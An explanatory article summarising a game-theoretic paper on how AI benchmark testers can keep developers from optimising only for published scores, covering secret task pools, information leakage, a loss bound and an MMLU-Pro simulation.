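*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, treats that question as a game between a tester and a developer. The tester wants models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others, perhaps from its own private tests, but cares only about its published score.

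If the tester announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Suppose the tester knows about mathematics and programming, while the developer also knows that its model gives poor medical advice in Swahili. Spending money to improve that advice won't raise the model's score. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set that leaves out some tasks can guarantee the best result for society.

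If the tester keeps its list secret and draws one task at random, the developer can't rule out a task such as medical advice in Swahili. It does best by improving its model on every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. The tester can encourage work even on a task the tester has never heard of, provided the developer believes the task might be on the list.

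The result depends heavily on that belief. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most

4 × *B* × *d*

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task, and *d* measures how far the developer's expectations differ from the tasks' real importance (0 if they match, 1 if they have nothing in common). If they match, the developer builds the best model it can for society. But the loss can never exceed *B* anyway, so once *d* reaches 0.25 the formula guarantees nothing. A developer that correctly guesses that the tester uses only English will ignore Swahili.

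One random task also gives a very noisy score. A model might draw its best subject while its rival draws its worst. Testing on more tasks reduces the noise, but each published task tells the developer more about what the tester is likely to ask next. Truong and colleagues measure this leakage with the ratio

*m* / (*m* + *N*)

where *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and *N* is the number of tasks that matter. Suppose *N* is 400 and a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points.

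| Tasks used and revealed each round | Typical error in one round's score | Leakage after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 2% |
| 4 | 10 points | 9% |
| 25 | 4 points | 38% |

An error of 20 points makes a ranking almost useless, but reducing the error to 4 points reveals a great deal about the tasks to the developer. A tester therefore can't get precise scores from a pool of tasks and also keep those tasks secret for long.

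The solution is to keep correcting the pool of test tasks. Testers can use complaints and incident reports to find tasks they have missed and add them before developers have learned the old pattern. The faster they do this, the more tasks they can safely reveal. Truong and colleagues conclude that publishing every task and updating rarely is the worst combination, and that many benchmarks do this.

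A simulation built from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, tested the theory. It had 400 tasks that drew on eight skills, and the tester at first knew only the tasks that did not involve four of those skills. The harm from leakage kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but rose and then fell with them.

The developers in this simulation were equations that always chose the best response, so it doesn't show how a real company would behave. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it for broken questions like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. And testers may not be able to make corrections fast enough. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.
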